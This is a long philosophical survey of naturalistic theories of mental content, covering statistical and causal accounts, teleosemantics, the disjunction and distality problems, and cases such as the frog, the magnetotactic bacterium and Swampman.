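Suppose the horse-keeper has met 500 horses and tokened "horse" for 450 of them, and has met 100 cows and tokened "horse" only for the 25 that were in the dark. The success rates are 90% for horses and 25% for cows, so on this theory "horse" means horse. But the class containing all the horses and the 25 cows in the dark has 525 members, and 475 of them triggered the token. Its success rate is 90.5%, half a percentage point higher than the rate for horses, even though it includes the mistakes.

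Rupert acknowledges that only the restriction to natural kinds excludes the class of horses and cows in the dark. He defends the restriction by appealing to the aim of a naturalistic theory, which starts with a list of mental terms and a list of the kinds that the natural sciences recognise, and looks for a relation that pairs them correctly. No science recognises horses and cows in the dark as a kind, so the class is not on the second list. It can be described in physical terms, but so can the class of all solid objects that have ever shattered a windscreen, which is not a natural kind either.

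This is a principled defence, but it makes the theory much narrower. The theory doesn't cover thoughts of chairs or bicycles, or any term whose meaning depends partly on the thinker's intentions, and Rupert doubts that it applies to most adults' term "horse". His best candidate is an infant's representation of objects in general. He hopes terms like this can help fix the meaning of others through further principles, which he doesn't supply in the 1999 paper.

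A natural kind can also be the wrong cause. Suppose a small child has heard "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" twenty times and thought of a pig nineteen times. She has seen ten real pigs and recognised four. The question's success rate is 95%, compared with 40% for pigs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which gives this example, assumes that a sentence counts as a linguistic natural kind. If so, her "pig" means the question on Rupert's account. Rupert could object that a natural kind must belong to a science that doesn't study meaning. But those sciences presumably include the study of speech sounds, and it would be odd if what a child means by "pig" depended on how we classify phonetics.

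### The token given the object, and the object given the token

The success rate is an estimate of P(token | object), the probability of the token given the object. P(object | token) is the probability that the object is there given that the token has occurred. The two can differ greatly, as they did for the rabbit's alarm, where the first was 77% and the second was 15% because harmless things greatly outnumbered predators.

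If content depended on the most probable cause of a given alarm, the alarm would mean that something harmless was nearby. It would be true about 85% of the time, and it would be unclear why the rabbit ran away. If content depends instead on which things trigger the alarm most reliably, the alarm means that there is a predator, since harmless things trigger it only 23% of the time when they are nearby. The alarm is then usually false, which matches intuition. So a statistical theory can allow a representation to be wrong most of the time, as long as the theory doesn't rely only on P(object | token), the probability of the object given the token.

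Usher (2001), in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content*, uses both probabilities. He starts from mutual information, a measure of how far one event changes the probability of another. For a representation R and a state of the world S, it is

MI(R, S) = log [P(R | S) / P(R)] = log [P(S | R) / P(S)]

The two fractions are always equal. A predator makes the rabbit's alarm about three times as likely as it otherwise is, and an alarm makes a predator about three times as likely. A harmless thing makes the alarm slightly less likely than average, even though harmless things cause most of the alarms. As Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, set out the theory, R₁ represents S₁ if two conditions hold:

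1. P(R₁ | S₁) > P(R₁ | S₂) for every other state of the world S₂.
2. P(S₁ | R₁) > P(S₁ | R₂) for every other representation R₂.

The first condition compares possible causes of one representation, so P(R) is the same for each cause and does not affect the comparison. For example, horses trigger "horse" more reliably than cows do. The second condition compares representations of one thing. Horses may trigger "mammal" as reliably as "horse", but a horse is more likely to be present when "horse" occurs than when "mammal" does, so "horse" rather than "mammal" represents horses.

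Eliasmith (2000), in *How Neurons Mean*, proposes a similar theory for groups of neurons. A neural state refers to whichever of its causes has "the highest statistical dependence with the neural states under all stimulus conditions". A response R and a stimulus S are statistically dependent if the occurrence of one changes the probability of the other, that is, if P(S | R) ≠ P(S). Eliasmith considers both P(R | S) and P(S | R). A neuroscientist who shows an animal a picture and records the response learns about P(R | S), which he calls the observer's perspective. The animal has only its own neural responses to go on, so P(S | R) is what matters from its perspective. Eliasmith thinks that neuroscientists have relied too much on the observer's perspective.

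### Good light gets into the content

Horses in good light trigger "horse" more reliably than horses in general. A theory that defines meaning by the strongest connection therefore risks making "horse" mean horse in good light. Ryder calls this the problem of ideal epistemic conditions. He points out that if we accept a weaker connection to avoid it, "tuba" could also cover a euphonium that looks like a tuba because a small person is holding it. The right strength also varies between concepts, because anger, for example, is harder to judge than temperature. Setting it separately for each representation would require knowing in advance what each one meant.

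The seriousness of the problem depends on the measure. Suppose 300 of the horse-keeper's 500 horses were in good light and triggered 297 "horse" tokens, and she also met 400 other animals, none of which triggered "horse". The last column of the table gives the average mutual information over all 1,000 meetings, which also accounts for the tokens a candidate leaves unexplained.

| Candidate for what "horse" means | P(token given candidate) | Average information (bits) |
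|---|---|---|
| Cow | 25% | 0.02 |
| Horse | 90% | 0.62 |
| Horse in good light | 99% | 0.40 |
| Horse or cow in the dark | 90.5% | 0.76 |

By the first measure, which Usher's first condition uses, the best candidate is "horse in good light". The average, which seems closer to Eliasmith's "under all stimulus conditions", counts against "horse in good light" because that candidate leaves out the 153 tokens that horses triggered in poor light. But the average favours "horse or cow in the dark", which leaves out no tokens. For "horse" to win, something else has to remove "horse or cow in the dark" from the list, and on the first measure it has to remove "horse in good light" as well. Rupert's restriction to natural kinds removes both, but it is not quite firm, because Rupert allows some combinations of kinds to count, such as female chimpanzees with the genital swelling that signals fertility,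 and admits to being uneasy about how many others this might let in.

There may be a less drastic way to remove the combined class. *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning* (Sober, Shapiro and Roche 2018) treats claims about what a state means as statistical models and compares them by the Akaike Information Criterion, which rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for each adjustable parameter. "Horse or cow in the dark" fits the tokens better, but it might need more parameters and so score worse. This method is promising for a scientist trying to find out what a state means. It is less clear why the simplicity of the scientist's model should determine what the state means.

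Requiring one candidate to win outright also causes problems. Different mixtures of light can have the same effect on the cones, so a state in the visual cortex might represent either of two mixtures. If one of them triggers the state even slightly more reliably, Usher's first condition excludes the other. His second condition prevents two states from representing the same thing. Artiga and Sebastián give the example of one network in the visual cortex and another in the auditory cortex that both follow the path of a moving object. Psychologists have proposed that infants benefit from such duplication, but on Usher's theory only the more reliable network would represent the path.

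Both conditions could allow ties or near-ties, as Rupert's theory does. But then a statistical theory can't distinguish a concept that covers two things from one that people regularly misapply.

### Bees and droneflies

Droneflies are harmless insects that look like honeybees, and predators that avoid bees may avoid droneflies too. Artiga and Sebastián suppose that 60% of the bees and droneflies a predator meets are droneflies, and that a state in its brain responds to 60% of each kind. Out of 100 insects, 24 bees and 36 droneflies trigger the state. The state seems to mean that there is a bee, or at least something dangerous, since it is otherwise hard to see why the predator passes up a harmless meal.

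Usher's theory can't give this answer, since bees don't trigger the state more reliably than droneflies do. On Rupert's rule for ties, the state would mean "bee or dronefly", and the predator would have made no mistake. Droneflies might even become the more reliable cause, in which case the state would mean "dronefly". This could happen when there are many mimics, because predators then gain by risking an attack on anything that looks like a bee, and bees may evolve to look less like typical bees as a result.

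Rupert discusses a similar case, in which males of another species trigger a female's mating response more reliably than males of her own. He says it isn't clear what the response should mean if the mistakes don't harm her and she still has offspring. He also doubts that animals are a good test for a theory of human thought, because people deliberate before they act. But Artiga and Sebastián point out that people could be in the predator's position too. Someone might use the word "bee" mostly for droneflies and still be able to think about bees.

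Artiga and Sebastián also object that, on these theories, killing some bees could change what an animal's mental state means. This seems too strong as an objection to success rates, because killing some bees doesn't change how reliably the others trigger the state. Using success rates does imply, however, that a representation can be wrong more often than right only if its wrong causes are more common than its right one. That was true of the rabbit, but there is no obvious reason it should be true of every frequent mistake.

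Usher still prefers statistics to biology. *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, Usher's later response to Ryder's theory of content, argues that an account of misrepresentation doesn't need biological functions. Artiga and Sebastián use the bee example to argue the opposite. The predator's response is useful because bees sting. Droneflies may reliably trigger the same response, but they don't sting.

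## Choosing the right cause by biological function

Teleosemantics is the family of theories on which a state's content depends on the biological function of the state, or of the mechanism that produces or uses it. On such a theory, the state that makes a predator avoid both bees and droneflies can mean "bee", or at least "danger", no matter how many droneflies trigger it.

### A standard that a thing can fail to meet

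A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but only pumping is its function. A heart that has stopped still has that function, which is why we can call it defective. A stone doesn't pump blood either, but it isn't defective, because pumping isn't its function. If brain states have functions too, a false belief could be a state that has a function but fails to perform it.

Most teleosemantic theories define a thing's function by its history. On the selected-effects account, the function of an organism's part is whatever earlier parts of that type did that helped the organism's ancestors survive and reproduce, and so led natural selection to favour the genes for it. This is roughly Karen Neander's 1991 definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) quotes. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, not because they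 thumped, and to say that a heart is "supposed" to pump is only to report this history. The definition refers to ancestors, effects and reproduction but not to meaning, so it meets the naturalistic constraint.

Something can have a function that it hardly ever performs. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) gives the example of sperm, nearly all of which die without fertilising an egg. Fertilising eggs is still their function, because the few that succeeded are the reason there are sperm today. Functions can also disappear. Penguins' flippers descend from wings but are not for flying, so some philosophers hold that only recent selection determines function.

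Cummins proposed a different account in 1975, on which a part's function is what it contributes to the present activity of a larger system. This account doesn't depend on history, but a stopped heart contributes nothing, so it is hard to see why pumping is still its function. Some defenders reply that a malfunction is statistically unusual behaviour. That may be true of hearts, but it can't explain the rabbit's false alarms, because the alarm was usually false.

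Genes can't explain the functions of most human concepts, since people don't inherit concepts such as that of a saddle. Learning can take the place of natural selection here, because it also keeps or discards things according to their effects. Suppose that a girl learning to ride has a brain state that makes her fetch a saddle. When a horse is there, she gets to ride, which strengthens the link between the state and the action. She gets no ride when the animal is a cow, so if the link survives, it does so because of the occasions when the animal was a horse.

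A thought that nobody has had before can still have a function. Papineau compares such thoughts to a chameleon's skin, which may turn a shade of brown that no chameleon has ever been. That shade has the function of matching the branch the chameleon is sitting on, because natural selection favoured the mechanism that matches skin to background. Similarly, a new thought can get its function from the system that combines familiar concepts.

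### A function of indicating, and a misled bacterium

Dretske's 1986 version of teleosemantics builds on his theory of information. A state indicates whatever it carries information about, so nothing can indicate falsely. But a state can fail to indicate what it has the function of indicating, just as a heart can fail to pump. In 1988 he explained how learning could give a state such a function. A state in the girl's brain indicates horses, and because it does, reward connects it to fetching a saddle. Years later, a cow on a dark night triggers the state, and she sets off for the saddle. The cow explains why she goes now, but the state makes her fetch a saddle because it indicated horses when she was learning. The state's function is therefore to indicate horses, so it is false when the cow triggers it.

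In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner (2022) poses a dilemma for this account. If indicating requires a perfect correlation during learning, the account faces Cummins's objection that learning is rarely perfect. If a weaker correlation is enough, the horse-keeper's detector indicated many things while she was learning, including horses, large animals, and horses or cows on dark nights. Rewards correlate with all of these to some degree, so the theorist still has to say which of them the detector has the function of indicating.

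Dretske himself raised a different problem, using certain marine bacteria that do badly in oxygen. Each contains tiny magnets called magnetosomes, which align it with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, the field slopes downwards towards magnetic north, so a bacterium that follows it swims down to the sediment, where there is little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby may lead the bacterium up into oxygen-rich water that kills it.

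The bacterium, which has no brain, seems to have made a mistake. Whether it did depends on the function of its magnets. If their function is to indicate water without oxygen, they gave a false indication. If it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they did so correctly, and the person with the bar magnet merely changed the field. Selection fits both descriptions, because the magnets helped earlier bacteria find safe water by lining them up with the field.

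Adding another sense doesn't settle what the bacterium's inner state means. If the bacterium could also find the sediment by its darkness, the state's function could be to indicate either magnetic north or dim light. Dretske argued in 1986 that a state has a definite meaning only in a creature that can keep learning new signs of the same thing, because no fixed list of signs would then cover everything the state might come to respond to. Bacteria can't learn in this way, so on his view they are not a clear case of error. Critics doubt that the requirement solves the problem, and it seems to imply that inborn perception has no content. Dretske appears to have dropped it as a general requirement by 1988.

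### What the user of a state needs

Ruth Millikan and Papineau look instead at what a state leads to. On Millikan's theory, every representation passes between a producer and a consumer. Selection or learning has fitted the two to work together. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive for cover. Diving helped earlier beavers only when there was danger and otherwise wasted their energy, so the slap means danger. More generally, a representation means the condition that must hold for the consumer's response to do its job in the way that helped such consumers survive.

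The producer and the consumer can be parts of one brain. In the rabbit's case, the visual system produces an alarm state, and the system that controls the muscles responds by making the rabbit run. Only the 39 flights from real predators helped the rabbit, saving it 741 units of energy in all. The alarm therefore means that there is a predator, even though most alarms are false. Papineau makes the same point about vervet monkeys, whose eagle call would mean "eagle" even if clouds and aeroplanes set off most of the calls.

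The theory gives a similar answer about the cow. The horse-keeper's "horse" tokens lead her to do things that work only with a horse, such as saddling it. These actions fail when the animal is a cow, so the token is false. Membership in the class "horse or cow on a dark night" doesn't explain why her past rides succeeded, even though every horse she rode belonged to it, because the cows in the class are no use for riding. This is a better answer to the disjunction problem than any of the statistical theories could give without a restriction to natural kinds.

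The answer is less simple for beliefs that people use in many ways. Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, notes that beliefs may feed into reasoning of every sort, with no particular behaviour tied to each one. The horse-keeper might use her belief to ride the animal, feed it, sell it or keep away from it. Papineau replies that each desire has the function of producing a certain result, and that a belief's truth condition is the one that guarantees that actions based on the belief will satisfy the desires behind them. If she wants a ride, the relevant condition is that there is a horse.

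However, she also needs true beliefs about where the saddle is and how to use it. Papineau handles this by applying the rule to whole sets of beliefs and then comparing sets that share a member. But even if all her beliefs were true, lightning might strike before she mounted. A condition that guaranteed success would have to exclude lightning, and her belief isn't about lightning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the account needs further changes and that it is unclear what they should be.

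A false belief can also be useful. Papineau imagines a thirsty monkey that heads for a stream, not knowing it has dried up, and finds a pool on the way. The monkey gets its drink, but the belief did not perform its function of coordinating the monkey's behaviour with water in the stream. Beliefs that help because they are false are harder to explain. For example, people who overestimate their social standing may be more enterprising as a result. Papineau answers that such a belief has two functions, boosting morale and guiding action, and that only the second determines its content. If the belief leads someone to enter a popularity contest for the prize money, they still need to be popular to win it. This seems right, although the theorist now needs a reason for choosing between functions as well as between causes.

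### The frog and the small dark thing

The most debated case is the frog. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues recorded from single fibres in the frog's optic nerve to find what made each one respond most strongly. They found four types of fibre, which responded mostly to patterns in the light rather than to its intensity. They were tempted to call one type "bug perceivers". According to the passage in *A system for detecting an accessible bug*, such a fibre responds best when a small dark object enters its part of the visual field, stops, and then moves about now and again. It responds in the same way if the lighting changes or if a picture of grass and flowers moves behind the object, but the background alone has no effect.

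Jörg-Peter Ewert showed how much the responses of frogs and toads depend on shape and movement. *Evolutionary aspects of self- and world consciousness in vertebrates* describes his finding that they treat a small horizontal stripe, which resembles a worm, as prey and a vertical stripe as a possible predator, although neither stripe is edible or dangerous. Species also differ in what they look for. In the experiment reported in *The dual rod system of amphibians supports colour discrimination*, toads chose between moving dummies by colour, while frogs mostly went for the darkest one.

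Suppose someone rolls a small pellet past a frog and the frog snaps at it. Whether the frog has made a mistake depends on what its inner state means, and its evolutionary history seems to fit several answers. Frogs that snapped at small dark moving things ate more flies, so they got more food and had more offspring. Fodor argued that if all the flies in a pond are small dark moving things, and all the small dark moving things there are flies, one can describe the frog's detector equally well as being for either. Neander pointed out that the problem remains even if the two don't always go together. Selection favoured the detector because it responded to small dark moving things and so provided food, which makes both facts part of the explanation.

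| What the frog's state means | Defender | Snapping at a pellet | Snapping at an edible crawling beetle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog food | Millikan | Mistake | Correct |
| Flying insect | Papineau | Mistake | Mistake |
| Small dark moving thing | Neander | Correct | Correct |
| Small dark moving food | Agar | Mistake | Correct |
| Fly, as a natural kind | Martínez | Mistake | Mistake |

Millikan's reason is that the snapping mechanism needs food to do its job, whatever the food looks like. Critics answer that it needs other things too. A diseased fly or a nearby crow would harm the frog, so perhaps the state means "healthy food with no crow about". Millikan replies that the frog's visual system can't have the function of producing states that match such a complicated condition, because nothing that reaches the eye carries information about it. But if most of the flies in the pond are healthy,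 it isn't obvious why the pattern on the retina carries information about food and not about healthy food.

Papineau asks where to stop along the chain from the frog catching an insect to swallowing it, digesting it and having offspring. He answers with an idea borrowed from Neander. The heart helps to keep the body supplied with oxygen, but its specific function is to pump, because if the lungs fail, the heart may still be doing its job. Likewise, if the frog catches an insect but can't swallow it, the fault doesn't lie in the system that turns the head and shoots out the tongue. That system's specific function is to catch flying insects, so the signal that guides it means "flying insect". Papineau had earlier held that the signal's meaning was indeterminate.

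Neander reaches a different conclusion because she looks at what produces the state. On her theory, a sensory state represents the cause that the sensory system has the function of responding to. Selection can only favour a sensitivity that earlier frogs had. A frog's eye responds to size, darkness and movement but not to nutrients, so the state means that something small, dark and moving is there. A frog can still make mistakes on this view. One with damage to its thalamus, a part of the brain, may snap at an experimenter's hand or its own leg, which are not small, dark, moving things.

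Papineau objects that Neander's theory gives the environment too small a role. A healthy frog that snaps at a flying speck of mud seems to have made a mistake, but on her view it has not. Neander defends her choice as useful to science, since theories of vision explain how the brain first extracts an object's visible features and only later arrives at anything else about it. Mendelovici and Bourget (2020), in *Kolors Without Colors, Representation Without Intentionality*, reply that one of her guiding principles, that perception must be sensitive to what it represents, is already a vague form of the causal theory, so it can't serve as independent evidence for a causal theory.

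Neander's theory also distinguishes two ways to mistake the cow for a horse at night. The horse-keeper's visual system may have a state whose function is to respond to a horse's shape. If dim light and noise cause that state when the cow's shape is different, the horse-keeper misperceives the shape. But if a hedge hides everything except a flank that is the same shape as a horse's, her perception is correct and only her resulting belief is false. Neander's theory covers sensory states but not beliefs, so it needs a further account to explain the second kind of error.

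Millikan's and Neander's theories assign different contents to the same mental state in a case invented by Paul Pietroski. Creatures called kimu have one enemy, the snorf, which hunts in the valley at dawn. A mutation makes some kimu respond to red and enjoy it, so they climb a hill each morning to see the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, and the mutation spreads. On Neander's theory, the new state means red, while on Millikan's it means that a place is free of snorf, although a kimu that has never seen a snorf would run into a crowd of them to reach a red flag.

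Papineau thinks Millikan's answer sounds wrong only because people imagine a kimu with ordinary sight, which it could also use to find apples or avoid blood. Such a creature would represent red on his theory too, because the state would serve many purposes. If the state only ever leads kimu away from snorf, he finds it natural to say it represents safety. This reply is fairly persuasive for the kimu. It also suggests that the frog is a poor guide to human beliefs, since the horse-keeper can use what she sees for almost any purpose.

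### Swampman

All these theories make content depend on history, so Swampman is a problem for them as he was for Prinz. In Donald Davidson's original 1987 version, Swampman is a chance copy of Davidson, whose friends can't tell the difference. Neither selection nor learning shaped Swampman's brain, so on standard teleosemantic theories he has no beliefs, and a swamp-copy of the horse-keeper that looked at the cow and went to get a saddle would not be making a mistake.

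Many people find this incredible, and consciousness makes it harder to accept. If experience depends only on the present state of the brain, Swampman has the same experiences as Davidson. When he has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that something is red, which is a state with content. Some defenders deny that experience depends only on the present brain, while others hold that a creature could have experiences without representing anything.

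Millikan and Neander accept that Swampman represents nothing and say that the contrary intuition is mistaken. Anything in nature as intricate as an eye comes from selection, so people habitually see functions wherever they see such structure, which misleads them in a case this strange. Millikan and Neander compare content to water. In 1700 people could imagine water that was not H2O, but such water was impossible because water is H2O. Likewise, if content consists in having a certain history, a Swampman with beliefs is impossible, however easy it is to imagine.

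Papineau allows that the everyday idea of representation may apply to Swampman. He claims only that selection is what representing states have in common in the actual world. If a Swampman really appeared, he says, the theory would be false. Critics such as Peter Schulte object that a theory of what content is should cover possible cases as well as actual ones.

Bence Nanay's account of function drops history altogether. On this account, a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness, so Swampman's eyes have functions from the start. Other philosophers have criticised the account heavily. Papineau argues for keeping history partly on the practical ground that nobody could work out how a brain processes information without asking what its parts are for, just as nobody could understand a watch without asking what the watchmaker intended. That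 is a good reason for scientists to study history, but it doesn't show that content consists in history, since a watch that formed by chance might still tell the time.

The swamp-copy objection is weaker if learning can create functions. A swamp-copy of the horse-keeper would then begin to acquire functions as soon as some of its responses succeeded and others failed. After enough rides, there would be as much reason to say that its "horse" tokens mean horse as to say that hers do. The account still has the odd implication that the copy would believe nothing on its first morning, even though it would behave exactly as she does.

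### Errors that a creature would correct

Buckner explains content by looking to the future instead of the past. Roughly, a representation means whatever it would come to track better over time, if it changed at all, as the creature learned from its failed predictions.

Suppose someone sees a plastic decoy and thinks "duck". From past experience, the brain also predicts quacking and feathers. When these don't appear, it adjusts, perhaps by giving more weight to quacking and less to shape. The brain only has to compare the signals it predicted with the ones it received, so it can adjust without being told that the object is not a duck. Adjustments that made "duck" respond to more decoys would lead to more failed predictions, so the thought tends to end up responding to ducks. It therefore means duck even before this process is complete, and applying it to the decoy is an error.

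The horse-keeper's "horse" works in the same way. If she shone a torch on the cow, she would see horns where she expected a mane, and her brain would become a little less likely to repeat the mistake. Such corrections would tie "horse" more closely to horses and less to cows in the dark, so the token is false even if she has no torch and never finds out. Buckner's example is his three-year-old daughter, who saw a tiger at the zoo and said "Look at the big kitty!" She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so no error-free period in her past could explain why this was a mistake, but children reliably learn the difference.

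Fodor remarked that frogs will go on snapping at pellets for ever, while a person who swats at something that only looks like a fly soon learns to stop. If so, the frog's state does not have this kind of content, and neither does the bacterium's. Buckner allows that they may have simpler kinds, which come from selection or conditioning. There is some evidence that frogs are inflexible. In the experiment with dummies, they had to choose by colour to get food, and after 120 trials they still chose no better than chance. But that experiment tested colour, and amphibians can form habits, so it doesn't show that a frog could never learn to ignore pellets.

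One advantage of Buckner's theory is that it suggests experiments. Biologists had long disagreed about whether ravens understand that others can see or only respond to the direction of another bird's gaze. Buckner and two colleagues trained ravens to look through a peephole and steal food that they had watched someone hide. Later, the ravens hid food themselves while a recording of another raven played behind a covered window. When the peephole was open, they behaved as they did when they could see another bird watching, although they now had no gaze to respond to. Buckner concludes that the internal state behind this behaviour had meant seeing all along, because the ravens could connect it to a new sign of being seen, but some sceptics remain unconvinced.

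A simpler, related view leaves out the long process of correction and counts a "horse" token as wrong when the predictions it supports turn out false. If the horse-keeper confidently expects to see a mane in the torchlight but sees horns, she was wrong. If she had thought a mane and horns equally likely, her state might fairly be described as meaning "horse or cow". This view captures much of what people mean by a mistake, and it applies to questions that never mattered to anyone's survival, such as whether a light in the sky is a star or a comet.

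But single predictions are an unreliable test. A real horse may refuse a carrot, and a good enough model of a horse would meet every expectation the horse-keeper formed from the gate. Buckner's theory handles the real horse better, since one refused carrot would not change the direction in which the keeper's concept was developing. The theory has more trouble with the model, as it does with any error that nobody could correct. Buckner accepts that if no evidence the keeper could ever get would lead her to exclude the model, her concept doesn't exclude it either.

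It also makes meaning depend on probabilities about the future. The child's "kitty" might have shifted towards tigers instead of cats, or split into two concepts. Buckner replies that the meaning depends on which change was by far the most likely in the child's surroundings, and welcomes the further questions this raises, such as what happens when no change is much more likely than the others. The child would then presumably have no definite concept yet, which may be true of some three-year-olds.

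### Where the user came from

Wu (2026) argues in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* that teleosemantics can't explain how representation began. The theory explains what a state means once a creature has mechanisms that produce states and others that use them as guides. But Wu says that a creature with such mechanisms is already organised as a representer. Using them to explain the first representation would be like explaining the first self-replicator by describing how genes copy themselves.

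Wu objects to the idea of a "user". If using a state as a guide already requires being sensitive to what the state is about, the theory has assumed the thing whose origin was in question. Wu does not object to natural selection, which involves no meaning, or to the theory's account of what existing states mean.

A defender can say that the first users needed no such sensitivity. The magnet in some ancestor of Dretske's bacterium happened to turn it downwards by physical force, and the cell swam into safer water without having to interpret anything. Selection then preserved the arrangement, and on a consumer theory that history makes the magnet's position mean that there is safe water below. Wu answers such replies by saying that a physical description doesn't explain why the physical states count as representations. But teleosemantics does offer an explanation, that representing just is guiding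 behaviour in a way that selection has favoured. Many people reject that claim because of Swampman, but it isn't circular.

The objection has more force against a richer notion of representation. Wu is concerned with states whose failures count as failures within the system's own organisation, not only to an outside observer. The bacterium doesn't register that the bar magnet has misled it, so its history can't explain how states of that kind arose. The horse-keeper with a torch notices her mistake, and Buckner describes how a brain can do this by comparing predicted signals with actual ones. But his account starts from simpler states that already have content, so it still relies on selection or conditioning to give those states their content.

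## Which link in the causal chain is represented

A rule that excludes cows on dark nights still leaves several candidates for what "horse" means. When the horse-keeper sees a horse in daylight, the horse causes her token, but so do the light from its coat, the image on her retina and the impulses in her optic nerve. The distality problem is to explain why the token represents the horse and not one of these nearer causes.

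Other senses raise the same problem. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dog's bark affects the brain through the eardrum and the stapes, a tiny bone in the ear, yet the hearer thinks of a dog, not a moving bone. Requiring normal conditions doesn't exclude the bone or the retinal image, because both are links in the chain even when conditions are perfect. Appealing to the learning period doesn't exclude them either, since every horse the child saw in the lessons affected the child's brain through a retinal image.

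### Causes that work together

Either a cow or a horse can cause a token without the other. A horse and its retinal image, however, both cause the token on the same occasion, with the horse acting through the image. Ryder reports that Pierre Jacob therefore calls the difficulty a conjunction problem.

In *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, Roche and Sober describe a logical chain and a causal chain that intersect at the content a theory should assign to a mental token. On the logical chain, being a horse entails being a horse or a cow. On the causal chain, a groom leads the horse into the field, the horse produces an image, and the image produces the token. A theory has to rule out the other candidates on both chains, and on the causal chain these come both before and after the horse. The groom, for example, also helped cause the token, but the horse-keeper isn't thinking about him.

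A theory that identified the wrong link as the one represented would also count as true most of the false beliefs it was meant to explain. On the dark night, the cow produced the kind of image that a horse might have produced. If "horse" meant that such an image was on the retina, the horse-keeper's belief would be true. Only unusual cases, such as a token caused by an electrode, would still count as mistakes.

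### The fuel gauge

The needle of a car's fuel gauge moves with the electric current in a wire, and the current depends on the level of fuel in the tank. Drivers take the needle to show the fuel level, because the designer built the gauge for that purpose and they use it that way. A mechanic who suspected the wiring could use the same needle to measure the current. Suppose a fault halves the current, so that the needle points to half when the tank is full. The driver's reading of the fuel level is then false, even though the mechanic's reading of the current is true and relies on the same physical chain.

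Nobody reads the horse-keeper's neurons in this way, and positing a reader inside her brain would only restart the regress of interpreters. A designer can intend the needle to show fuel rather than current, but natural selection, which takes the designer's place in teleosemantics, has no intentions. Balthazar reports in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics* that Neander accepts that a toad's visual system has the function of responding to patterns of light as well as to worms. The system responds to worms by responding to light, and she holds that a system selected for doing one thing by doing another was selected for doing both.

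### Why statistics favour the nearest cause

Theories that compare probabilities tend to identify a representation's content with a cause that is too near it in the causal chain. Artiga and Sebastián call this the wrong distality attribution problem. Their example is the fusiform face area, a part of the brain that responds to faces. Suppose faces trigger a network there more reliably than any other object does. Signals from the eyes pass through the thalamus before reaching the network, and activity in the thalamus will normally predict the network's firing better than faces do. On Usher's or Eliasmith's theory, then, the network seems to represent activity in the thalamus rather than faces.

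The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a horse produces a horse-like image 90% of the time, such an image triggers "horse" 95% of the time, and without the image the token occurs 1% of the time. Suppose too that, once the image is there, it makes no difference what produced it. Then

P(token | image) = 0.95

P(token | horse) = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.856

The horse could match the image only by producing it every time, and it could never do better.

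It can help to compare how probable each cause is given the token, instead of how probable the token is given each cause. Horses produce many kinds of image, depending on their distance and posture. If a horse is present for 80% of the tokens, and no single kind of image precedes more than 10% of them, the horse is the most probable cause of a given token. But the cause is even more likely to be a horse or a cow, so this measure brings back the disjunction problem.

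Roche and Sober's *Disjunction and Distality* shows how general the conflict is. It examines eight ways of defining content by probabilities, two of them equivalent, and 240 combinations of them. Some could solve the disjunction problem and some the distality problem, but none could solve both. The test was lenient, since a theory passed if it gave the right answer for even one possible set of probabilities. The failure of every theory is strong evidence that a causal theory needs something besides probabilities.

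Eliasmith adds the requirement that a state can't represent anything connected to it by a computation inside the brain, which would exclude the thalamus. Artiga and Sebastián object that many people define computations as operations on representations. On that definition, the theorist must know what represents what before applying the rule. The rule also fails to exclude photons, which are outside the brain, and it wrongly rules out cases where a brain state represents another state of the brain or body. Rupert's restriction to natural kinds doesn't exclude photons either, because photons belong to a natural kind.

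### Too many routes to list

Fodor points out that almost any pattern of stimulation can lead someone to think that a horse is near, given suitable earlier brain states. No particular pattern is necessary, and the list of sufficient patterns is endless. He holds that there can be a law that horses cause "horse", but not a law that these patterns do, because the set of them is too open-ended to figure in a law of nature. Since he requires a law between a representation and what it means, he concludes that "horse" means horse rather than any pattern of stimulation.

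Without this point about laws, asymmetric dependence would not exclude the whole set of stimuli, because horses can trigger the token only through a member of that set.

Fodor's answer is plausible for beliefs, which can draw on anything a person knows. Ryder points out that it fails for early stages of vision with fixed wiring, where the set of effective stimuli may be large but is not open-ended. Fodor could accept that these early states represent patterns on the receptors. The same conclusion would be hard to accept for perception generally, since people seem to see horses, not patterns on their retinas.

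Dretske similarly noted in 1981 that if several retinal states can trigger the same neural state, the neural state doesn't indicate which of them has occurred. But as Roche and Sober observe, it still indicates that one of them has, so a long disjunction of retinal states remains a candidate for the neural state's content. Dretske tried to rule out this disjunction in 1986 by requiring that the creature be able to learn new signs. Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, illustrates this with a kangaroo rat that can detect rattlesnakes by sight and sound, and later learns to detect them by smell. At any one time, only a limited set of stimuli can trigger the rat's snake state, but the set changes as the rat learns, while the snake stays the same.

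One could reply that the state means something different each time the rat learns a new stimulus. Garson answers that content should follow function, and that no mechanism common to the species has the function of responding to one rat's present list of stimuli. Its function is to respond to whatever stimuli the rat's learning recruits. This is a good reply to anyone who proposes a fixed list. It is less clear that it shows that the state represents the snake, since "whatever stimuli learning recruits" still describes events at the sense organs.

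A seminar abstract from the University of Oslo (2023) announces a solution based on counterfactuals, or what would have happened if things had been different. The most obvious counterfactual test wrongly selects the image over the horse, because the horse-keeper would have had a token if the image had been there without the horse, but not if the horse had been there without any image. The test favours the horse only when the horse is compared with one particular image, because if the horse had stood elsewhere in the field, it would have triggered the token through a different image.

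### Neander's principle

Neander solves the problem by adding a rule about causal distance. As Mendelovici and Bourget word it, the Distality Principle holds that if the rest of her theory determines several contents, "only the most causally distal of these contents is represented". The theorist first lists everything the visual system has the function of responding to by producing a given state. For the toad, the list includes a worm-like object, the light from it and the image on the retina. The object is the earliest cause on the list, so the state represents the object. The rule doesn't imply that "horse" represents the groom who led out the horse, because nobody's visual system has the function of responding to grooms by producing "horse".

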